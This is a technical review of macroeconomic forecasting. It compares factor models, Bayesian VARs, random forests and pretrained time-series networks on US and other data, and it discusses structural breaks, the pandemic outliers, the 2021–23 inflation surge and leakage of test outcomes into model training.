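The large model's error falls by 60 per cent between the two periods, while the naive forecast's falls by 82 per cent. If the periods are equally long, the relative MSFE for both together is 0.53. A forecaster who sees only that number would expect the model to nearly halve the error, but in present conditions it is no more accurate than the naive forecast.

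The same thing happens with the consumer price forecasts in the 1999 study. Pooling 1970–83 and 1984–96 gives the Phillips curve a relative MSFE of about 0.84, because the earlier years account for four-fifths of the autoregression's total squared error. Pooling studies does not solve this problem. Eickmeier and Ziegler combined 52 studies of factor forecasts and found that factors narrowly beat small models of inflation and that more series helped, but Stock and Watson point out that this analysis did not control for the sample period.

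Monetary policy may be one reason the predictable part of inflation shrank. Suppose falling unemployment points to higher inflation, and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates until its inflation forecast is back at 2 per cent. Unemployment then no longer predicts inflation, although it still affects it. The remaining movements in inflation come from shocks the central bank did not foresee, which a forecaster with the same data would probably miss too.

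### Changing relations and the choice of sample

In a factor model, both the loadings of the series on the factors and the coefficients of the equation that predicts the target can change. Small, unrelated changes in the loadings do little harm, because they largely cancel when the forecaster averages over many series.

Larger changes in the loadings can make a panel appear to have more factors than it does. Suppose one factor drives a panel, and half of the series double their loadings on it midway through the sample while the others keep theirs. No single set of loadings fits both periods, so principal components analysis yields two factors. Breitung and Eickmeier based a test for structural breaks on this effect.

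Changes in the forecasting equation don't average out, because there is only one target, so the length of the estimation window matters. Suppose a single predictor has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 1, and the coefficient drifts in one direction by 0.002 a month. With a window of R months, sampling error in the estimated coefficient adds about 1/R to the MSFE. The estimate also reflects the average coefficient over the window, which is about R/2 months out of date, and this adds about (0.001R)².

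| Window, months | From estimation | From outdated data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| 80 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| 160 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 320 | 0.003 | 0.102 | 0.106 |

The best window is about 80 months. That is too few for least squares with 100 predictors, so a large model must use older data, shrink its coefficients more heavily or compress the predictors into factors.

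Factor regressions make the choice of window harder, because the window also affects the estimated factors. Djogbenou proposes a procedure for this case:

1. Estimate the factors and the regression on a long pilot window, and let the loadings and coefficients follow straight-line trends up to the latest month. This gives a reference forecast.
2. For each shorter candidate window, estimate an ordinary factor regression and make a forecast.
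3. Choose the window whose forecast is closest to the reference.

The method lowered the MSFE substantially in simulations, but Djogbenou did not test it on real data. The theory assumes that coefficients change smoothly and that the number of factors stays fixed, so it doesn't cover sudden breaks.

### The observations of 2020

The pandemic produced values far outside the range of earlier data. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2022, revised August 2026) applies FRED-MD's usual outlier rule to the December 2024 vintage. The rule flags 40 of the 126 series for April 2020 alone. Even with those 40 values dropped, the first factor falls so far that earlier recessions are barely visible on the same scale.

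A few such months can dominate a regression. Suppose a forecaster estimates an AR(1) without a constant from 300 months of growth with a variance of 1 and gets a coefficient of 0.3. Adding one pair of months, with growth of −15 followed by +6, lowers the coefficient to zero, because the pair adds −90 to a sum of products that was 90.

Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri proposed keeping these months in a VAR but giving them a larger error variance. Their model multiplies the usual errors by a factor s_t, which equals 1 until February 2020. The factor is estimated separately for March, April and May, and then declines gradually towards 1. If s_t is 15 for the extra pair in the example, that pair has a weight of 1/s_t², or 1/225, in the estimation, and the coefficient stays at 0.298.

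Deleting the pandemic months would give almost the same coefficients. But Lenza and Primiceri found that forecasters who delete them greatly underestimate the uncertainty about the future, because the model then leaves out the turbulence of those months.

Hamilton and colleagues deal with the problem when they construct the factors. They regress each series on twelve of its own values from at least two years earlier and extract principal components from the residuals. These residuals are two-year forecast errors, which add up many monthly shocks, so a single extreme month stands out less. Only two series count as outliers in April 2020. The method also removes the need to choose a transformation for each series. Its drawback is that an extreme month distorts the residuals again two years later. Their activity factor jumps in April 2022 because the economy was far stronger than the data for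 April 2020 would have predicted.

### Factors against autoregressions, 1970 to 2024

Hamilton and colleagues also tested whether adding six lags of one factor to an autoregression improves its forecasts. The table shows MSFEs relative to the autoregression without the factor, for consumer price inflation over the next twelve months and growth in industrial production over the next six. The standard factors come from FRED-MD with its usual transformations, and the two-year factors come from the residuals just described.

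| Target | Test period | MSFE of autoregression | Standard factor 1 | Standard factor 2 | Two-year factor 1 | Two-year factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1970–1996 | 5.32 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 1.33 |
| | 1997–2014 | 4.21 | 1.22 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| | 2015–2024 | 3.64 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 0.96 |
| Industrial production | 1970–1996 | 38.66 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| | 1997–2014 | 22.61 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
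| | 2015–2024 | 87.37 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.94 |

Standard factor 1, which mainly measures real activity, lowered the forecast error for inflation by 38 per cent before 1997 but raised it by 22 and 30 per cent in the later periods. The relation between factors and activity also changed. Standard factor 2 halved the error for industrial production twelve months ahead in 1970–1996 (relative MSFE 0.49) but raised it by 26 per cent in 1997–2014.

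Short-term forecasts of production held up better. One month ahead, standard factor 1 had a relative MSFE of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.93 in the three periods. These figures may overstate the factors' accuracy, because Hamilton and colleagues estimated the factors from data that extended past the date of each forecast. The failures for inflation are more convincing because they occurred despite this possible advantage.

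The pandemic dominates the production results for 2015–2024. The autoregression's one-month-ahead MSFE was 507, compared with 59 in 1997–2014. If errors in ordinary months stayed the same size, exceptional months accounted for almost nine-tenths of the total squared error. The Chicago Fed index had a relative MSFE of 2.29 for production six months ahead, which probably reflects its extreme values in 2020 more than its usefulness in other years.

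### The inflation of 2021–2023

The surge in inflation after the pandemic was the largest in four decades, so it might have restored the advantage of models with many variables. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) tests forecasts of year-over-year inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland over a period that includes the surge, using about 20 series for each economy. The table shows US RMSFEs in percentage points for 1986 to April 2025. The no-change forecast is Atkeson and Ohanian's rule applied to monthly data.

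| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.398 | 0.865 | 1.265 | 1.864 |
| Autoregression in changes | 0.362 | 0.849 | 1.254 | 1.873 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.364 | 0.856 | 1.266 | 1.911 |
| Bayesian VAR, Minnesota prior | 0.486 | 0.935 | 1.318 | 1.931 |

Neither large-data method beat the autoregression at any horizon. A year ahead, the factor model's MSFE was 5 per cent above the no-change rule's, and the VAR's was 7 per cent above. Only a random forest, a machine-learning method, did clearly better at that horizon. The VAR's errors were almost the same with a diffuse prior, which barely shrinks the coefficients, so this Minnesota prior was probably too loose to shrink them much. The test therefore provides little evidence about a well-shrunk VAR.

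Grob and colleagues were mainly interested in calibration, which means that outcomes fall in each part of the forecast distribution as often as the forecast implies. They measured the evidence against calibration with a running score that starts at 1 and grows when outcomes depart consistently from the forecast probabilities. If one-month-ahead forecasts are calibrated, the score has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100.

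In the euro area, the VARs' scores rose very quickly in 2021–22, as many inflation figures fell in the tails of the forecast distributions. The factor model's one-month score stayed near 1 until late 2022 and then rose to about 10 million, because its distributions were too narrow. The score of the simple autoregression also rose sharply. In the United States, the VARs' worst period was the financial crisis of 2008–09. A conventional test of the factor model's one-month forecasts over the full euro area sample found no problem, because the good years offset the bad ones.

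Bargman and colleagues tested a different way of combining predictors, on US core inflation, which excludes food and energy. They assume that all the variables in a Phillips curve measure one hidden force, price pressure, which affects inflation over several quarters:

π_t = c + β₁z_{t−1} + … + β_F z_{t−F} + e_t,

where π_t here stands for the change in quarterly inflation and z is a weighted sum of the n observed variables. Least squares chooses the weights and the βs together to fit inflation. With three variables and eight lags, the model has 12 coefficients instead of 25.

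They ran 3,968 combinations of variables and forecast up to eight quarters ahead, using data as first available where possible. At that horizon, 45 per cent of the hidden-force models beat every univariate benchmark, compared with 4 per cent of ordinary Phillips curves. But the gains were small. No model's improvement over a simple moving-average model was significant at the 5 per cent level, and very few had an MSFE at least 10 per cent lower than that model's.

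The most accurate of these models forecast the 2021–2023 surge reasonably well but were less consistent in other years. Bargman and colleagues identified them after the fact, so someone forecasting in 2020 could not have known which to use. They also warn that a few volatile years can lead a forecaster to choose a model that works only in a crisis.

### Why inflation and activity differ

Measures of economic activity move closely together. In the study by Hamilton and colleagues, the first two-year factor alone explains almost two-thirds of the variance of a typical output or income series and more than half for a typical labour market series. Orders, hours and payrolls therefore help to measure the current state of the economy. Because a recession or recovery lasts for several months, measuring that state better improves near-term forecasts. Activity a year ahead depends more on shocks that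 haven't happened yet.

Prices also move together, and two factors explain 66 per cent of the variance of the median price series. But a simple average of past inflation already captures much of the slow part of this movement. The rest depends partly on events outside the domestic economy. *Slack and Cyclically Sensitive Inflation* (Stock and Watson, 2019) found that some components of inflation have a strong and stable correlation with activity, mostly prices that are well measured and set domestically. Prices that are set internationally or poorly measured have a weak or unstable correlation. Total inflation includes both kinds, so adding more activity series improves the measure of activity, but activity moves only some of the prices.

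The link between inflation and activity may still matter when activity changes a lot. In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson imagined a forecaster who learns that unemployment will jump by 2 percentage points next quarter. Going by the average results since 1985, the forecaster should ignore this news, but Stock and Watson suspected that most forecasters would lower their inflation forecast anyway, and thought that this could be justified.

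## Machine learning and pretrained models on the same data

Newer methods forecast a typical US series slightly better than large VARs and factor models, and a few series much better. It is less clear that they gain from using more variables. Many forecast each series from its own past alone and use other series only in training, to learn how many kinds of data tend to behave.

### Random forests

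In a VAR, a factor model or a lasso regression, doubling a predictor's surprise doubles its effect on the forecast. A random forest, which averages the forecasts of several hundred regression trees, does not have this restriction. Each tree sorts past months into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment was below 5 per cent and whether credit spreads were widening. Its forecast is the average outcome in the latest month's group. Because a single tree overfits badly, each tree uses a random resample of the months and only some of the predictors at each split.

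In 2021 Marcelo Medeiros and co-authors forecast US inflation from the large FRED-MD panel with many machine-learning methods and found the random forest most accurate. In 2022 Philippe Goulet Coulombe and co-authors found that nonlinearity was the feature of machine learning that improved forecasts most, especially in times of financial stress and high uncertainty, while factors remained the best way to handle a large panel. Grob and colleagues later found that the forest also had an advantage for inflation with a US panel of only about 20 series, so a forest can be useful without a hundred predictors.

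### Forecasting an unfamiliar series

A forecaster has to estimate a VAR or a random forest on the data at hand, but can use a pretrained time-series model without estimating it first. The model's developers train a neural network once, on a very large number of series from many fields, and then fix its parameters. The forecaster supplies the history of a new series, and the network immediately returns a forecast. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting.

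To train a network, developers cut a series at some date, give the network the first part and compare its forecasts with the second. They adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error and repeat with another series. Many of these networks forecast several quantiles instead of a single value. For the 90 per cent quantile, the penalty is 0.9 when the outcome is one unit above the forecast and 0.1 when it is one unit below, so the average penalty is lowest when nine in ten outcomes fall below the forecast. The 50 per cent quantile, or median, serves as the point forecast.

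Most of the networks are transformers, the design behind chatbots. A transformer divides the history into patches of consecutive values, 32 at a time in Google's TimesFM-3, and combines information from the patches using weights that depend on the history. An estimated VAR applies the same coefficients whatever the latest data look like, whereas a transformer with fixed parameters can extend a smooth trend in one series and predict a return to the average in another.

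The network learns something much like a prior from its training series, whereas Litterman wrote his down as a rule. Suppose that half of the training series follow an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8 and the other half are white noise around zero. The network then receives a short history that is three times as likely under the AR(1) as under white noise. The probability that the series follows the AR(1) is therefore 0.75, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, times the latest value. A network trained to minimize squared error on enough such series will come close to this forecast.

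That makes the choice of training series important, and economic series are usually a tiny share of them. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), the training data of Moirai, a pretrained model from Salesforce, are 60 per cent energy data and 0.1 per cent economic and financial data.

### Models that read other series

Early pretrained models mostly forecast one series at a time. *Chronos-2* (2025) introduced an Amazon model of the same name that can use several related series together, including covariates, which are series that may help predict the target. Moirai and TimesFM-3 can do this too. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) built *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, 46 with covariates, and found that pretrained models often lose accuracy by ignoring the covariates.

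For economic data, the evidence that reading series jointly helps comes from groups of closely related series. A later paper, *Chronos-2* (2026), tests the model on the components of German consumer prices for 2021–2025. When the model forecast each component separately, it was about as accurate as standard statistical methods such as ARIMA, which adds differencing and past forecast errors to an autoregression. Reading the components together made it significantly more accurate. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) also reports gains from reading series jointly for US Treasury rates and, to a lesser extent, share prices.

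Both papers compare joint and separate forecasts from the same model, so any advantage from having seen the data in training should affect both kinds of forecast alike. But Treasury rates of different maturities move together far more than the series in FRED-MD do, so the two tests can't show whether housing starts and bond spreads would help the same network predict payrolls.

### How the answers can leak into a test

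To test a VAR at a past date, a forecaster withholds all later data. That isn't enough with a pretrained model, because its developers may already have trained it on that data. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2025) tested five pretrained models on FRED-MD. The developers of three of them, including the most accurate, Moirai, listed many of the test series among their training data.

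Researchers cannot reliably detect such an overlap from the model itself, so fev-bench relies on developers to report which of its data sets they trained on. Shchur and colleagues consider this the only practical option for a public benchmark.

A pretrained model that had memorised even a small share of the outcomes could show a gain typical of this field. If it recalled 5 per cent of the outcomes exactly and otherwise had the same errors as an AR(1), its MSFE relative to the AR(1) would be about 0.95, and its relative RMSFE about 0.975.

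Revised figures are another source of leaks. A network trained on today's GDP figures for 2008 has learned from numbers that nobody had in 2008. According to Carriero and colleagues, revisions change the first estimate of annualized GDP growth by more than one percentage point on average. Giving the network first-release data when it forecasts doesn't solve this problem, because the revised figures have already shaped its parameters.

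Despite these possible advantages, only two of the pretrained models in the 2025 test, Moirai and an early version of TimesFM, could compete with a simple autoregression. These two were about as accurate as Bayesian VARs and factor models, or slightly less so. They forecast a handful of series very well but occasionally produced unreasonable numbers. They did relatively better after the pandemic, a period their training data included. Fine-tuning, or further training on data closer to the task, brought no significant improvement.

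### Training MACROCAST on simulated data

Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST, published in June 2026, to close both leaks. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million in Chronos-2, which made it practical to retrain for every monthly vintage. It is a recurrent network rather than a transformer, and it processes the history one month at a time, updating a fixed-size summary of everything so far, much as the Kalman filter updates its estimate of the factors. Unlike in the basic Kalman filter, the weight on a new observation depends on the observation's value.

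The training has four steps:

1. Pretrain the network on about ten million artificial series, with patterns such as trends, seasonal cycles, sudden breaks and isolated spikes. This takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor and uses no real data.
2. For each vintage, fit a factor model with up to three factors, Bayesian VARs for groups of series and for the whole panel, and an AR(2) for each series. Simulate panels of 400 months from each of them.
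3. Build further panels by joining random stretches of the vintage's actual data, each two to eight years long.
4. Fine-tune the network on all these panels, which takes about nine minutes per vintage.

For each vintage, 900 of the 2,100 panels are reordered real data, so the fine-tuning does not rely on simulations alone. None of the data are from after the vintage. Chib and Tan (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, also train a network on real and simulated data, but simulate from a structural model of the economy.

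A network can forecast better than the VARs and factor models that generated much of its training data, and a likely reason is that it has learned from several kinds of process. As in the AR(1) and white noise example, its forecast can fall somewhere between the forecasts those processes imply, which limits the error when one of them suits a series badly.

Some hindsight remains, because Carriero and colleagues took the transformation code for each series from work on revised data, and the people who designed the artificial breaks and spikes knew about 2008 and 2020. Neither seems likely to matter as much as having seen the outcomes. The MACROCAST page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has separate parameters for each vintage, so other researchers can check the results.

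### A typical series and payrolls

The real-time test covers 123 series and about 300 forecast dates from August 1999 to December 2024. It excludes forecasts for the first half of 2020. The table shows RMSFEs relative to an AR(1), first for the median series and then for payroll employment. Horizons count from the month the data came out, so a forecast "one month ahead" is for two months after the last month the data cover. Moirai2-Small is a newer version of Moirai with about ten million parameters.

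| Model | Median, 1 month | Median, 3 months | Median, 12 months | Payrolls, 1 month | Payrolls, 3 months | Payrolls, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 | 0.855 | 0.925 | 1.042 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 | 0.873 | 0.913 | 1.022 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.807 | 0.938 | 1.009 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.948 | 0.963 |
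| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.747 | 0.851 | 0.900 |

MACROCAST's one-month median of 0.971 is equivalent to a relative MSFE of 0.943, compared with 0.958 for the factor model and 0.982 for the VAR. These gains are small, but MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for 86 per cent of the series one month ahead and for roughly 75 per cent a year ahead. The VAR's share fell from 53 per cent to 17 per cent.

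The median does not show which series VARs and factor models are most useful for. One month ahead, the VAR's MSFE for payrolls was 27 per cent lower than the AR(1)'s, and the factor model's was 24 per cent lower. Employment forecasts also gained the most from a large panel in Bańbura and colleagues' 2010 experiment. For the unemployment rate, the VAR did much better than MACROCAST, with a relative RMSFE of 0.814 against 0.958. A year ahead, though, the VAR was less accurate than the AR(1) for both payrolls and the unemployment rate.

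MACROCAST's MSFE for payrolls one month ahead was 44 per cent below the AR(1)'s, but part of this gap may reflect a weak benchmark. An AR(1) for payroll growth uses only the latest month, which includes noise that a forecast from a longer history can partly average out. For example, if payroll growth were the sum of random noise and a persistent component that follows an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.95, each with a variance of 1, the best forecast from the whole history of payrolls alone would have an MSFE 15 per cent below the AR(1)'s one month ahead.

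The VAR and the factor model could also use several lags of payrolls, so the same caution applies to their gains. Carriero and colleagues did not include a longer autoregression in the comparison or test whether MACROCAST forecasts payrolls less well without the other 122 series. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of any model's advantage comes from those series.

### Which variables the models used

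Carriero and colleagues also report medians for 18 headline indicators and for a set of 30 series, but they fitted the VAR and the factor model to the full panel in every case and changed only which series they scored. The VAR's one-month median was 0.991 for all 123 series and 1.000 for the 18 headline ones. These medians show which series a large VAR predicts well, but not whether a VAR fitted to only the 18 headline series would predict them better.

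The VAR may also have been at a disadvantage. Its relative RMSFE for the federal funds rate was 1.557 one month ahead, which Carriero and colleagues attribute to the FRED-MD codes, which turn the rate into its monthly change. They nonetheless used the sum-of-coefficients prior and Sims's related single-row prior, both designed for series in levels. Choosing the tightness by marginal likelihood allowed the data to weaken these priors, but a large VAR in levels might still have forecast better.

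MACROCAST's advantage was largest around the 2001 recession and in the financial crisis of 2008–09, especially for payrolls, unemployment and the funds rate. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the calm years of the mid-2000s and 2016–2019, and it forecast the funds rate much better than MACROCAST when the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022–23.

Chronos-2 had its largest gains in housing. A year ahead, its median relative RMSFE for housing starts and permits was 0.762, compared with 0.921 for MACROCAST, 1.023 for the factor model and 1.034 for the VAR. US housing went through a large boom and bust during the test period, so if Chronos-2 had memorized any of the outcomes in training, that could have improved its forecasts considerably. A larger network trained on more varied data might also forecast housing better without having memorized the outcomes, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

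### BISTRO and inflation's own past

Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, fine-tuned Moirai on the BIS's macroeconomic data, covering 80 countries. An article in the BIS's quarterly review, *BISTRO* (2026), tests the fine-tuned model on consumer price inflation, using only 240 months of past inflation. For the United States, BISTRO was more accurate than both an AR(1) and the original Moirai at horizons of three, six and twelve months, but not at one month. Results for advanced economies outside the United States and the euro area were mixed, partly because of large errors for the United Kingdom and New Zealand in 2023–24.

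The test years were 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24. The BIS team left these years out of the training data but kept the years in between, so BISTRO's forecasts for 1995 use parameters trained partly on data from later decades. The team also ignored data revisions, although these are small for most price indexes.

In the article's most striking example, from the inflation surge of June 2021, BISTRO predicted that high inflation would persist, while the AR(1) predicted a return to the historical average. However, BISTRO's training data included 2021 and 2022. The article argues that a model that had memorized the surge would have reproduced it exactly, but partial memorization could also have improved the forecast. Atkeson and Ohanian's no-change rule would be a better benchmark here than the AR(1), because it would also have predicted that high inflation would last.

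BISTRO can also take other series as inputs. When the BIS team assumed higher oil prices, BISTRO's inflation forecast rose, and larger oil price increases had a more than proportional effect. Moirai's forecast did not change. The network evidently learned to use oil prices through fine-tuning on economic data, but the article does not test whether this makes its inflation forecasts more accurate.

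### Forecasts for months after the training data

A simple way to ensure that a model hasn't memorized the outcomes is to forecast a period that began after its training data ended. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, did this with TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter network that Google released in August 2026. They forecast 101 FRED-MD series from January 2025 to June 2026, each from its own past values over the 20 years up to December 2024.

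Forecast error was measured as the average absolute error divided by the average error of a simple forecast over the series' history, so lower scores are better. TimesFM-3 averaged 0.607 and an automatically chosen ARIMA model averaged 0.540. The medians were closer, at 0.426 and 0.411, and statistical tests showed no significant difference between the two methods. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, after short-term interest rates were cut in 2024, it predicted that they would fall much further than they did.

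All 101 forecasts start from the same month, so the test covers only one episode, across many related series. Ebrahim and colleagues also used revised data for every method and did not test TimesFM-3's ability to use several series together. Still, they found no sign that a much larger network extracts more information from a series' own past than an ARIMA model does.

### Chronos-2 and VARs on panels of different sizes

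A May 2026 working paper by Pablo Guerron-Quintana, S. Kumar and Z. Liang addresses the number of variables more directly by comparing Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. According to Carriero and colleagues, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was greatest in crises. Fine-tuning it on a short economic sample made it less accurate for most variables and horizons, which Guerron-Quintana and his co-authors attribute to overfitting.

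Because they used Chronos-2 as Amazon released it, their test does not rule out either leak, and memorized outcomes would help most in a crisis, when other methods make their largest errors. An average advantage over VARs also does not show whether Chronos-2 became more accurate as the set of variables grew. Testing that would require giving the same network 3, 20 and 100 series and scoring its forecasts of the same targets each time, using only months after its training data ended.
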